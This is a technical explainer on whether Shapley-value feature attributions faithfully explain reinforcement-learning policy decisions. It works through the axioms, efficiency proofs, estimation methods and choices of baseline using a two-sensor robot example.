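# Do Shapley attributions faithfully explain a policy's decision? The efficiency property and what it does not guarantee

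## What does it mean to explain a policy's decision with Shapley values?

Shapley values are a rule for dividing a number among the things that jointly produced it. The rule comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how the members of a group might share what they earn together. Since about 2010 researchers have also used it to explain machine-learning models, treating the model's output as the group's earnings and the model's inputs as the members. Each input receives a share, positive or negative, of the difference between the output in the case at hand and the output in a reference case. More recently, researchers have applied the method to policies, the functions that choose actions for robots, game-playing programs and other reinforcement-learning agents.

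The shares always add up to that difference, but people who read them usually also want to know why the policy acted as it did. How well the shares explain this depends on what readers mean by "why" and on several choices that someone must make before calculating them.

### A policy and one of its decisions

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. Its policy maps each state to an action or, more often, to a probability for every available action. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return, which is the total future reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. In current systems the policy is typically a neural network, and it is hard to tell from the network's weights why one action ranked above another.

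A state usually splits into features, such as a vehicle's speed, its two coordinates or a sensor reading. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, use these features as the units of explanation. They also insist on specifying whether an explanation is of the agent's behaviour, the return that behaviour earns, or a prediction of that return. A feature can matter a lot to one of these and not at all to another. A decision is part of the agent's behaviour, so for a stochastic policy the natural quantity to divide among the features is the probability of the action.

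A small invented case will serve throughout. A robot has two obstacle sensors, *a* and *b*, each of which is either on or off. Its policy stops the robot with these probabilities:

| Sensor *a* | Sensor *b* | Probability of stopping |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0.1 |
| on | off | 0.6 |
| off | on | 0.3 |
| on | on | 0.9 |

Both sensors have just come on, and the robot has stopped. An engineer asks how much each sensor contributed to the stop. Strictly, Shapley values can only explain the policy's 0.9 probability of stopping. With the same readings, the robot would have driven on one time in ten, and no division of credit between the sensors explains why the policy sampled stopping this time.

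### From Shapley's rule to the first uses on policies

Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953 in "A value for n-person games". Alvin Roth's *Introduction to the Shapley value* (1988) describes the idea as a way to put a number on what it is worth to play a game. Other fields were interested in how the rule treats people whose usefulness depends on who else is there. Beechey and colleagues illustrate it with a parliament of 100 members, where two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Votes pass by simple majority, which any two parties can form together but none can reach alone. The rule therefore gives each party one third of the credit, even the party with 2 seats.

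Statisticians adopted the Shapley value before machine-learning researchers did. Kruskal in 1987 and Lipovetsky and Conklin in 2001 proposed it for linear regression, to divide a model's explained variance among its predictors (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020, *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*). This gives one set of shares for a whole dataset, so it does not explain any particular prediction.

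Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) extended the use of Shapley values to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*. Earlier general methods hid one feature at a time and checked whether the prediction changed. Štrumbelj and Kononenko illustrated the problem with this approach using the expression "1 OR 1", whose result is 1. Hiding either value alone leaves the result certain to be 1, so both values score zero. They instead considered every subset of the features, including the empty one. If neither value is known and all four combinations are equally likely, the chance of a 1 is three quarters. Knowing both values raises that chance by one quarter, which is split equally, so each value receives one eighth.

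Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, gave the approach its now common name, SHAP, and released a software package for it. They observed that six existing explanation methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all express an explanation as a constant plus one number for each feature that is present. They argued that among explanations of this form, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. One of these, "local accuracy", requires the numbers to add up to the model's output. The paper had more than 29,000 citations by October 2025, according to van Batenburg's (2025) thesis, *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*. Van Batenburg also found a gap in the paper's main theorem, because Lundberg and Lee had treated a further condition, symmetry, as redundant. Van Batenburg constructed a counterexample and showed that the theorem holds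 once symmetry is restored as an assumption.

A policy is a function from inputs to numbers, so the SHAP package can be run on it. Rizzo and colleagues did this in 2019, Wang and colleagues in 2020, and others followed. Zhang and colleagues instead applied the package to a value function, which estimates the return an agent can expect from a state. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) objected that this work had no theory of what the resulting numbers mean for an agent. The work had also adopted, mostly without comment, the package's assumption that the features are independent of one another. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek tried to supply the missing theory with their own framework. Work on policies has continued since. *ReShap* (2026), for instance, again treats state features as the players and the policy's output as what they jointly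 produce.

In the mid-2000s, *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* applied Shapley values to the neural networks that control evolved artificial agents. The players were elements of the network, and the data came from disabling several of them at once. Later work with SHAP treats the inputs as the players instead, and the two analyses can give quite different answers.

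### The calculation

Game theorists describe a cooperative game by a set of players, here the features, and a characteristic function *v*. A coalition *S* is any subset of the players. For a policy, *v*(*S*) is the policy's output, such as the probability of stopping, when only the features in *S* are present. The amount that feature *i* adds on joining a coalition, *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*), is its marginal contribution. With *F* for the set of all features and *n* for their number, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

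$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr).$$

If the features are added one at a time in a random order, the fraction is the probability that the features added before *i* are exactly the members of *S*. The members of *S* can be added in |*S*|! orders and the features after *i* in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders, out of *n*! orders in total. A feature's Shapley value is therefore its marginal contribution averaged over all the orders.

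One thing has to be in place before the robot's sensors can arrive in any order. The policy has an output for "on" and for "off", but none for "absent". The simplest convention, and the one for this example, is to choose a baseline, the state with both sensors off, and to set every absent sensor to its baseline reading. (Other conventions fill in absent features from data, and they can give different shares.) The four coalitions then correspond to the four rows of the robot's table, and two orders of arrival remain to be averaged:

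| Order of arrival | Sensor *a* adds | Sensor *b* adds |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| *b*, then *a* | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 |
| Average | 0.55 | 0.25 |

So *a* receives 0.55 and *b* receives 0.25. These shares add up to 0.8, the difference between the baseline probability of 0.1 and the observed 0.9. If the engineer had asked about driving on instead of stopping, the shares would have been −0.55 and −0.25, because whatever raises one of the two probabilities lowers the other by the same amount.

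Exact Shapley values for two sensors require four evaluations of the policy, one for each coalition. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so twenty features require more than a million evaluations. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes ways to reduce this computation, including training a second model to predict the shares directly. Most published Shapley values for large models are estimates.

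### The axioms

A uniqueness theorem sets this average apart from other ways of splitting 0.8. Shapley wrote down conditions that a fair division should meet and proved that only this averaging rule meets them all. Machine-learning papers usually list four conditions.

Efficiency, also known as completeness, requires that the shares add up to the whole difference between the full coalition and the empty one:

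$$\sum_{i\in F}\phi_i(v)=v(F)-v(\emptyset).$$

Many game theory texts set *v*(∅) to zero and leave out the last term. We keep it because a policy still has some probability of stopping when no feature is present.

Symmetry requires that interchangeable features get equal shares. If *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) for every coalition *S* that contains neither *i* nor *j*, then φ<sub>i</sub>(*v*) = φ<sub>j</sub>(*v*). This is why the party with 2 seats gets the same share as each party with 49. The robot's sensors are not interchangeable, because *a* alone brings the probability to 0.6 and *b* alone only to 0.3.

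Under the dummy axiom (some authors call it nullity), a feature that never changes the value *v* gets a share of zero: if *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) = *v*(*S*) for every *S* without *i*, then φ<sub>i</sub>(*v*) = 0. If the robot also had a battery gauge that its policy ignores, and the gauge's reading were also set to a fixed baseline when absent, the gauge would get a share of zero and the sensors would keep their 0.55 and 0.25.

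Additivity concerns two games with the same players. If *v* and *w* are their characteristic functions, then

$$\phi_i(v+w)=\phi_i(v)+\phi_i(w).$$

Beechey and colleagues state a slightly stronger version, linearity, which also allows the games to be scaled, and they explain what it means for policies. Suppose that at every step the robot tosses a fair coin. On heads it follows the policy in the table, and on tails it stops with probability 0.5 whatever the sensors read. Both sensors have a share of zero under the second policy, so in the mixture each should receive half of its earlier share, 0.275 and 0.125. Calculating the shares directly from the mixed probabilities gives the same numbers. Linearity does not imply that the policy itself adds up the effects of its inputs. In the robot's policy, the effect of *a* depends on *b*, since *a* adds 0.5 when *b* is off and 0.6 when *b* is on.

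In their 2025 framework, Beechey and colleagues mistakenly describe the dummy axiom as a consequence of the other three. Splitting the total equally among all the features satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, yet it would give the ignored battery gauge a third of the credit for stopping. Shapley's own list had only three axioms, but the first combines efficiency with the dummy condition, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*.

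The theorem picks out one way of dividing a given characteristic function. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods of this type, points out that the corresponding result for SHAP leaves the choice of that function open. Two people who fill in the absent sensors differently can both satisfy every axiom and still report different shares for the same decision.

### Faithfulness, and three claims about the same numbers

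The axioms describe a fair way to divide a payoff among parties who each have some claim to it. Sensors have no claims, and an engineer who asks about them wants an accurate account of how the policy works, which is usually called a faithful explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, and their definitions also apply outside language processing. They call an explanation faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's output, and they distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either quality without the other. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind, for example when a judge relies on it to understand a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

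On their view, human approval therefore cannot be evidence of faithfulness. They imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and would make better decisions, even though the highlighting has no connection with how the model works. The robot's engineer faces a milder form of the same problem. If *a* is the front sensor, a share of 0.55 against 0.25 looks about right, but that impression reflects only what the engineer expects.

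Jacovi and Goldberg found that researchers were testing faithfulness without an agreed formal definition of it. They also argued against treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, so a critic can always find an input on which it does not match the model. They proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs. This advice suits Shapley values well, because counterexamples to their faithfulness are easy to build. A counterexample proves that a guarantee does not exist, but it does not show how often the problem arises in a trained policy.

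Even a notion that comes in degrees needs a definite meaning, and much of the confusion begins when it lacks one. We might naturally report the robot's result as "Sensor *a* contributed 0.55 to the decision to stop." A reader may take this as a claim about arithmetic, about how the robot would respond to other readings, or about what goes on inside the network.

The baseline of 0.1 and the shares of 0.55 and 0.25 add up to 0.9. Efficiency guarantees a sum of this kind for any policy and any characteristic function, whether the network is well trained, badly trained or random. Kernel SHAP, the estimation method that Lundberg and Lee introduced, forces its estimates to add up to the correct total, so the total can be exact even when the individual shares are poor estimates.

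A sensor's share can differ from the change in the policy's output when that sensor is switched off. Switching *a* off while *b* is on lowers the probability of stopping from 0.9 to 0.3, a drop of 0.6, but *a*'s share is 0.55. That share is the average of this effect and the 0.5 that *a* adds when it comes on while *b* is off. Similarly, switching *b* off while *a* is on lowers the probability by 0.3, but *b*'s share is 0.25. The discrepancy is small in this example and the shares rank the sensors correctly, so an engineer could ignore it with little harm. It is larger in "1 OR 1", where changing either value alone to 0 leaves the answer at 1 even though each value has a positive share.

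Shapley values cannot establish the claim about the inside of the network, because networks that work differently can have the same values. One network might compute the robot's probabilities by multiplying the two signals and adding the result to their separate effects. Another might have a separate unit for each of the four combinations. Both could reproduce the table exactly, and with the same baseline they would then have the same characteristic function and the same Shapley values. Some researchers would not count this as a failure. One assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind existing tests is that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under that assumption, the two networks do not differ in any way that an explanation should capture. Jacovi and Goldberg report the assumption without defending it, and it is hard to accept for anyone who hopes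 to learn from an explanation which part of a network to inspect or repair.

We can test both the claims about responses and the claims about inner workings with interventions, by changing an input or an internal state and comparing the result with what the explanation implied. An explanation is causally faithful if the two agree. Efficiency guarantees the sum of the attributions, but none of the listed axioms involves an intervention, so they do not determine whether Shapley values are causally faithful to a policy.

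## What do efficiency and additivity prove?

Efficiency is easy to prove, and the proof shows that the sum of the attributions depends only on the policy's output with every feature present and its output with none.

### Why the shares always add up

Take any order of adding the features, and write $S_k$ for the coalition of the first $k$ of them, so that $S_0$ is empty and $S_n$ is the full set *F*. The *k*th feature contributes $v(S_k)-v(S_{k-1})$ when it joins. Over the whole order, the contributions add up to

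$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}\bigl(v(S_k)-v(S_{k-1})\bigr)=v(S_n)-v(S_0)=v(F)-v(\emptyset),$$

because every value in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Mathematicians call such a sum telescoping. Every order has the same total, so the average over all orders has that total too. The weights do not matter: we could favour some orders over others, or use a single order, and the sum would still come out right.

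Van Batenburg proves the same result by collecting terms. Consider a coalition with *s* members that is neither empty nor full. When we add up all *n* Shapley values, *v* of this coalition enters positively once for each member, who might have joined last, and negatively once for each outsider, who might join next. Its overall coefficient is

$$s\,\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}-(n-s)\,\frac{s!\,(n-s-1)!}{n!}=0.$$

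Only the full coalition, with coefficient 1, and the empty one, with coefficient −1, remain.

Both proofs assume only that *v* assigns a number to every coalition. If a programming error replaced the robot's 0.6 (only *a* on) with 0.2 and its 0.3 (only *b* on) with 0.7, the shares would change from 0.55 and 0.25 to 0.15 and 0.65. Their ranking would reverse, but they would still add up to 0.8. With twenty features, all but two of the roughly one million coalition values could be random numbers without changing the total. A correct sum is therefore no evidence that the method represents absent features sensibly.

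The sum also says little about the individual shares, since it is one equation with as many unknowns as there are features. In the robot's case, all of these pairs satisfy it:

| Share of *a* | Share of *b* | How the pair arises |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | *a* always joins first |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | *b* always joins first |
| 0.8 | 0 | *a* takes everything |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | an equal split |
| 0.55 | 0.25 | the Shapley value |

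### How additivity selects one division

Symmetry and the dummy axiom do not narrow the choice for this decision, because the two sensors are not interchangeable and neither is irrelevant. Justifying 0.55 and 0.25 therefore requires comparing this game with others, which additivity makes possible.

The usual proof of uniqueness breaks a game into simple pieces. For a set *T* of features, the unanimity game $u_T$ gives 1 to every coalition that contains all of *T* and 0 to every other coalition. Once we subtract *v*(∅), we can write any characteristic function as a weighted sum of unanimity games, in exactly one way. For the robot,

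$$v(S)-0.1=0.5\,u_{\{a\}}(S)+0.2\,u_{\{b\}}(S)+0.1\,u_{\{a,b\}}(S).$$

The other axioms determine the shares in each piece. In the first, *b* is a dummy, so *a* receives the whole 0.5. In the second, *a* is a dummy, so *b* receives the whole 0.2. In the third, the sensors are interchangeable, so each receives 0.05. Additivity then requires each sensor's share in the whole game to be the sum of its shares in the pieces, which is 0.55 for *a* and 0.25 for *b*. The same steps work for any number of features, so only one rule can satisfy all four axioms.

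Without additivity, other rules can satisfy the remaining axioms. Kumar and colleagues consider one that gives nothing to dummy features and divides the total equally among the rest. It satisfies efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom, and it gives the robot's sensors 0.4 each. But if we apply it to the three pieces separately and add the results, we get 0.55 and 0.25, so it violates additivity.

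The importance of the uniqueness theorem therefore depends on whether additivity is a reasonable requirement. Kumar and colleagues quote a 1994 textbook by the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who called the axiom "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". They add that the sum of two games has no very clear meaning. They do find the axiom useful for linear models with independent features. In these models, a feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, whereas the equal-split rule gives the same share to every feature that has any effect. They argue that Shapley values can be as uninformative as the equal split for models that are not additive.

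For policies, coin-toss mixtures like the one described earlier give the sums a meaning. Consider one policy that stops if either sensor is on and another that stops only if both are. A fair coin toss between them stops the robot with probability one half when one sensor is on, and always when both are. A toss between "stop if *a* is on" and "stop if *b* is on" produces the same probabilities. If a mixture's shares are the averages of its parts' shares, then the average shares of the "either" and "both" policies must equal those of the two single-sensor policies. Requiring this averaging for every mixture, together with the other axioms, singles out the Shapley value. An engineer can still reject the requirement for other reasons.

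### SHAP's version of the theorem

Lundberg and Lee reach the Shapley formula without mentioning additivity. They adapt a 1985 theorem by the game theorist Young and state three conditions:

- Local accuracy is efficiency for a model's output.
- Missingness gives a share of zero to any feature that is absent from the input being explained. It never comes into play when all of a policy's inputs are present.
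- Consistency concerns two models. If a feature's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in the second model as in the first, its share must be at least as large too.

Consistency, which replaces additivity, ties a feature's share to its own marginal contributions. If those are identical in two games, applying the condition in both directions shows that the shares must be equal. The equal-split rule violates consistency. Suppose retraining lowers the robot's stopping probability from 0.3 to 0.2 when only *b* is on, and from 0.9 to 0.8 when both sensors are on. Sensor *a* still adds 0.5 on its own and 0.6 after *b*, but an equal split of the new total cuts its share from 0.4 to 0.35.

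Van Batenburg's counterexample to the claim that symmetry is redundant has two features, each worth 1 alone and together worth 3. A rule that always adds the features in the same order gives them 2 and 1. This rule meets all three of Lundberg and Lee's conditions, yet it treats two identical features differently.

Van Batenburg found two further problems, both involving missing features. First, the formula printed in the SHAP paper can violate local accuracy. In one example with a missing feature, the shares add up to 1 instead of 2. Second, symmetry, as the paper's supplement appears to define it, conflicts with the other conditions. A missing feature must receive zero, and symmetry can then force a zero share on a present feature that accounts for the whole output. Van Batenburg fixes these problems by applying symmetry and consistency only to the features that are present. The ordinary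 Shapley formula over those features is then the only solution. This change does not alter the Shapley values of a policy whose inputs are all present.

### Why this action rather than that one?

Kumar and colleagues draw on Miller's (2019) review of social science research, which found that people's explanations usually answer a question of the form "Why P rather than Q?" Shapley values always include one such contrast, between the outputs for the observed input and the baseline. Additivity, extended to differences, allows a second contrast, between two actions.

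Suppose the robot can stop, slow down or keep going, and its stopping probabilities are the same as before.

| Sensors on | Stop | Slow down | Keep going |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| only *a* | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| only *b* | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| both | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

With both sensors off as the baseline, each action has its own pair of Shapley values:

| Feature | Stop | Slow down | Keep going | Sum |
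|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.35 | 0 |
| *b* | 0.25 | 0.10 | −0.35 | 0 |

An engineer who asks why the robot stopped rather than slowed down can subtract the second column from the first. Sensor *a* contributed 0.75 to the difference and *b* contributed 0.15. If the question is why the robot stopped rather than kept going, the contributions are 0.90 and 0.60. Sensor *b* therefore matters much more to the second question, because it raises the probability of slowing down as well as that of stopping. In general, for actions *x* and *y*,

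$$\phi_i(v_x-v_y)=\phi_i(v_x)-\phi_i(v_y).$$

We need no new calculation, as long as we remove features the same way for both actions. The total is still a change from the baseline. The first pair adds up to 0.9 because the probability of stopping was 0.1 lower than that of slowing down at the baseline and is now 0.8 higher.

The zeros in the last column are no accident. With any set of features present, the robot must do something, so the probabilities of its actions add up to 1:

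$$\sum_x v_x(S)=1\quad\text{for every } S.$$

Adding a feature never changes this sum. In the game formed by summing over actions, every feature is a dummy and has a share of zero, and by additivity

$$\sum_x\phi_i(v_x)=\phi_i\Bigl(\sum_x v_x\Bigr)=0.$$

A feature can therefore make one action more probable only by making others less probable, and its attributions sum to zero across all actions. This holds for probabilities but not in general for logits, the unnormalised scores from which a network computes those probabilities.

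Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, object to explaining each of a classifier's output probabilities separately. A policy that chooses among several actions has the same kind of output. They argue that the ratios between the probabilities in a distribution are what matter. In their method, each feature's contribution is itself a probability distribution, and contributions are combined by multiplying them and rescaling the result to sum to 1. They prove that their rule is the only one that satisfies versions of linearity, symmetry and efficiency adapted to this way of combining contributions. The method needs every probability to be above zero, so it could not handle the last row of the robot's table as it stands. The zero-sum result shows that separate explanations at least do not contradict one another,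 although they measure differences in probability rather than ratios.

An ensemble behaves like a coin-toss mixture. If the robot acts on the average of five networks' probabilities, each sensor's share is the average of its shares in the five networks. This can hide disagreement, since shares of 0.3 in one network and −0.3 in another cancel out. The rule does not cover an ensemble that takes a majority vote, because that does not average the probabilities. It can also fail if we fill in absent features from the states that each policy visits, since different policies visit different states.

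In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduce Counterfactual Shapley Values, a method that gives each feature a share of the difference in expected return between the best action and an alternative. The shares are therefore amounts of return, not probability. To find the value of a coalition, they train a separate policy that observes only the features in it. They tested the method on small grid worlds and on two standard tasks, FrozenLake and Taxi.

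In one grid world, the agent observes its two coordinates, and the best move is always to the right, which changes the second coordinate. In the starting corner, the ordinary Shapley values of the coordinates are 3.2 and 7.8 for the best action and 3.2 and 5.8 for the next best. The contrastive values are 0 and 2, which correctly point to the second coordinate. These are exactly the differences between the two ordinary pairs, and the same holds for the rest of the table, up to rounding.

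By additivity, anyone who has the Shapley values for two actions can compare the actions by subtracting one set of values from the other, although Shi and colleagues claim that no earlier Shapley method could compare actions. Part of their evidence against the ordinary values is also wrong. In their table, the second coordinate has the larger share for the best action in every state. They report that the first coordinate sometimes does, but the numbers they quote are for other actions. The contrast between two actions is still useful because it removes whatever a feature contributes equally to both.

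### Exact sums from inexact estimates

It is tempting to check estimated Shapley values by adding them up. For several popular methods this check cannot fail.

Kernel SHAP treats the calculation as a regression. It looks for shares whose sum over each coalition comes as close as possible to that coalition's value, by minimising

$$\sum_{S}\pi(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-\phi_0-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \pi(s)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}.$$

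The denominator is zero for the empty and full coalitions, so their weights are infinite and the fit there must be exact. Lundberg and Lee explain that software can avoid the infinities by first using these two constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns. The sum is then correct before the regression uses any intermediate coalition. Van Batenburg proves in full that the regression over all coalitions gives the exact Shapley values.

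In the robot's case, *a* alone is worth 0.5 more than the baseline and *b* alone 0.2 more, while the shares must add up to 0.8. The best fit splits the remaining 0.1 equally, giving 0.55 to *a* and 0.25 to *b*. If we save computation by evaluating only the coalition of *a* alone, the regression fits that 0.5 exactly and leaves 0.3 for *b*. If we evaluate only the coalition of *b* alone, it gives 0.6 to *a* and 0.2 to *b*. Both estimates are wrong even though they add up to 0.8.

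A method that estimates each feature's share from separate random samples does not have this built-in constraint. If its total is wrong, the estimates contain an error, but a correct total could still come from errors that cancel.

For policies, the problem of computation is worse, because an agent visits many states and its policy changes during training. Beechey and Şimşek address this with FastSVERL, the method they introduce in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*. It uses two additional neural networks. The first learns the characteristic function: it receives a state with some features masked and learns to predict the probability the policy gives to an action. Since many states look the same once masked, the best it can do is predict the average over them, and that average is the quantity required. The second network takes a state *s* and an action *x* and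 outputs a share for each feature. Its training minimises the average, over states, actions and coalitions, of

$$\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\hat\phi_i(s,x)\Bigr)^2,$$

with coalitions drawn in proportion to Kernel SHAP's weights. Nothing in this objective forces the shares to add up to the full difference. FastSVERL therefore measures the shortfall after training and adds an equal part of it to every feature:

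$$\phi_i\approx\hat\phi_i+\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(v(F)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{j}\hat\phi_j\Bigr).$$

Beechey and Şimşek prove that if the network can represent the true values and training finds the best possible solution, the corrected shares are exact for every state the policy visits. For the robot, a perfectly trained network would output 0.5 and 0.2, and adding half of the missing 0.1 to each gives the Shapley values. But the correction produces the right sum from any output. If an untrained network output zero for both sensors, the correction would change the shares to 0.4 and 0.4.

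The zero-sum result offers a better check here. FastSVERL corrects each action's attributions separately, so a feature's shares need not sum to zero across actions. An engineer could add up those shares, and a total far from zero would reveal an error that the efficiency check cannot detect.

Beechey and Şimşek measured accuracy on tasks small enough for exact calculation, mainly a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states. They divided the agent's expected return among the features. The mean squared error of the shares, and of the characteristic functions behind them, fell below 0.01. A value near that limit would mean a typical error of about 0.1. Errors in the first network also carried over into the second. A variant that replaces the first network with single sampled states took about half as long to train, and its shares were as accurate as those learned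 from exact coalition values.

The largest version of the game had 36 features, which makes almost 69 billion coalitions, and at least 280 billion states. To explain action probabilities at this size, the first network needed about 1.2 million training updates and the second about 0.7 million, about as many as for the versions with 24 and 30 features. Once trained, the second network produces all the shares for a state and action in a single pass. Beechey and Şimşek did not record the computing time, and computing exact values for this version was infeasible. They caution that the low training loss in these large games does not measure accuracy, since the second network may have learned to explain the first network's mistakes.

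Scores with no connection to Shapley's axioms can also be made to add up. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, start from counterfactuals, which are altered inputs that change a model's decision. One simple score counts how often a feature differs between the original input and its counterfactuals. These scores do not generally add up to the change in the decision, which is 1 when a "yes" becomes a "no". Albini and colleagues therefore divide the credit for each counterfactual equally among the features it changes, so the total is always 1.

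Their example is a model with six inputs, all equal to 1. It answers "yes" if the first input is 1 and either the second is 1 or the third and fourth are both 1. The counterfactual sets the first five inputs to 0.

| Input | Normalised frequency | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/5 | 7/12 |
| 2 | 1/5 | 3/12 |
| 3 | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/12 |
| 5 | 1/5 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 |

Both columns add up to 1, but the normalised frequency gives the fifth input as much credit as the first. The model ignores the fifth input, whereas the answer can never be "yes" without the first. Albini and colleagues prove that the two methods agree if every change in the counterfactual is necessary to alter the decision.

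They also measured how much the normalisation mattered, using models trained on two loan datasets and one census dataset. Over 1,000 examples, they compared the feature rankings before and after normalisation using Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings. Forcing the scores to add up hardly changed the rankings, with average values of tau between 0.97 and 0.99. Restricting the counterfactuals to necessary changes had a much larger effect on these frequency scores, with averages between 0.03 and 0.77.

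## What does it mean to remove an input from a policy?

The robot's shares of 0.55 and 0.25 depended on setting each absent sensor to "off". A trained policy has no output for a partial state, so whoever calculates the shares has to decide what "absent" means, and that choice can change the shares entirely.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that turns right at a junction, where a road sign gives the direction and distance to its destination. They imagine two agents that both turn right when they see the whole sign or only the direction, and both choose at random when they see neither part. When they see only the distance, agent A chooses at random but agent B turns right. For both agents, seeing the whole sign raises the probability of turning right from 0.5 to 1. Shapley values attribute all of this 0.5 increase to the direction for agent A, but split it equally between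 the direction and the distance for agent B, giving 0.25 to each. Someone who watched the two agents only at fully visible signs could not tell them apart.

One option is to train a new policy for every subset of the features, as Shi and colleagues do. Beechey and colleagues object that training may never converge if the agent cannot tell important states apart. Even if it does, the new policy has been trained on a different problem and need not share the flaws of the one we want to explain. Another option is to feed the network a special value for "unknown", but a network trained without this value has not learned to treat it as missing. Most methods therefore keep the original network and replace each missing input with ordinary values.

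### Four ways to fill the gap

Let $\pi(x\mid s)$ be the probability that the policy gives to action *x* in state *s*. We write $s_S$ for the readings of the features in coalition *S*, and $\bar S$ for the features outside it. With a fixed baseline state $s'$, as in the earlier examples, the characteristic function is

$$v(S)=\pi(x\mid s_S,\,s'_{\bar S}).$$

The marginal characteristic function replaces the baseline with a random state *Z*, drawn from some collection of states:

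$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(x\mid s_S,\,Z_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The present features keep their observed readings and the absent ones take their readings from *Z*, whether or not the two sets of readings could occur together. The conditional characteristic function averages only over the states that agree with the present features:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\pi(x\mid Z)\,\big|\,Z_S=s_S\bigr].$$

If the features are independent, the marginal and conditional versions are identical. Otherwise they generally give different Shapley values, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* points out.

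For a policy, an obvious collection of states is the one that the policy itself visits. In 2023 Beechey and colleagues proposed the function

$$v(S)=\sum_{z}p^{\pi}(z\mid s_S)\,\pi(x\mid z),$$

where $p^{\pi}(z\mid s_S)$ is the long-run probability that an agent following the policy is in state *z*, given that it observes $s_S$. This is the conditional characteristic function with the policy's occupancy distribution, which describes how often the policy visits each state. In their later framework, Beechey and colleagues prove that, of all the policies that use only the features in *S*, this one deviates least from the original, measured by the average squared difference in the action's probability. They also allow for other choices, including the marginal one. In 2026 *ReShap* adopted the visited-state version, on the grounds that simply masking features can present a policy with states outside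 its experience and make the attributions unreliable.

Shares calculated this way depend on where the robot goes as well as on what the network computes. If we move the robot to a building with more obstacles, the shares can change even though the network's weights stay the same. The policy can also create correlations between inputs. A robot that has learned to brake near obstacles will usually be moving slowly when a sensor is on, so its speed reading can receive credit for a stop even if the network ignores speed when deciding whether to stop.

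### A sensor that the policy ignores

Suppose the robot's policy stops exactly when sensor *a* is on. Sensor *b* always copies *a*, and *a* is on half the time. Both sensors are now on, and the robot has stopped. The coalitions have these values:

| Features present | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| only *a* | 1 | 1 |
| only *b* | 0.5 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

In the marginal column, *a* adds 0.5 whether it joins first or second and *b* never adds anything, so their shares are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional column, either reading reveals the other. Whichever sensor joins first adds 0.5 and the second adds nothing, so each receives 0.25. Both pairs add up to 0.5, but the network never reads *b*. (With both sensors off as a fixed baseline, *a* would receive 1 and *b* would receive 0, because the robot never stops in that state.)

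Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an equivalent example to argue against the conditional version, which gives credit to *b* even though the network doesn't use it. They explain that this only seems to contradict the dummy axiom, which gives zero attribution to a feature that makes no difference, because the axiom applies to the characteristic function and not to the network. In the conditional game *b* is not a dummy, since *b* alone raises the value from 0.5 to 1. Shapley's theorem still holds, but it doesn't guarantee zero attribution for an input the network doesn't use.

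Suppose instead that the network reads *b* and ignores *a*. The marginal shares swap, while the conditional shares stay at 0.25 each. The two policies act identically as long as the sensors work, but if *b* fails and stays off, the first policy still stops for obstacles and the second does not. An engineer could tell which sensor the robot relies on from the marginal values but not from the conditional ones.

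### The network or the data?

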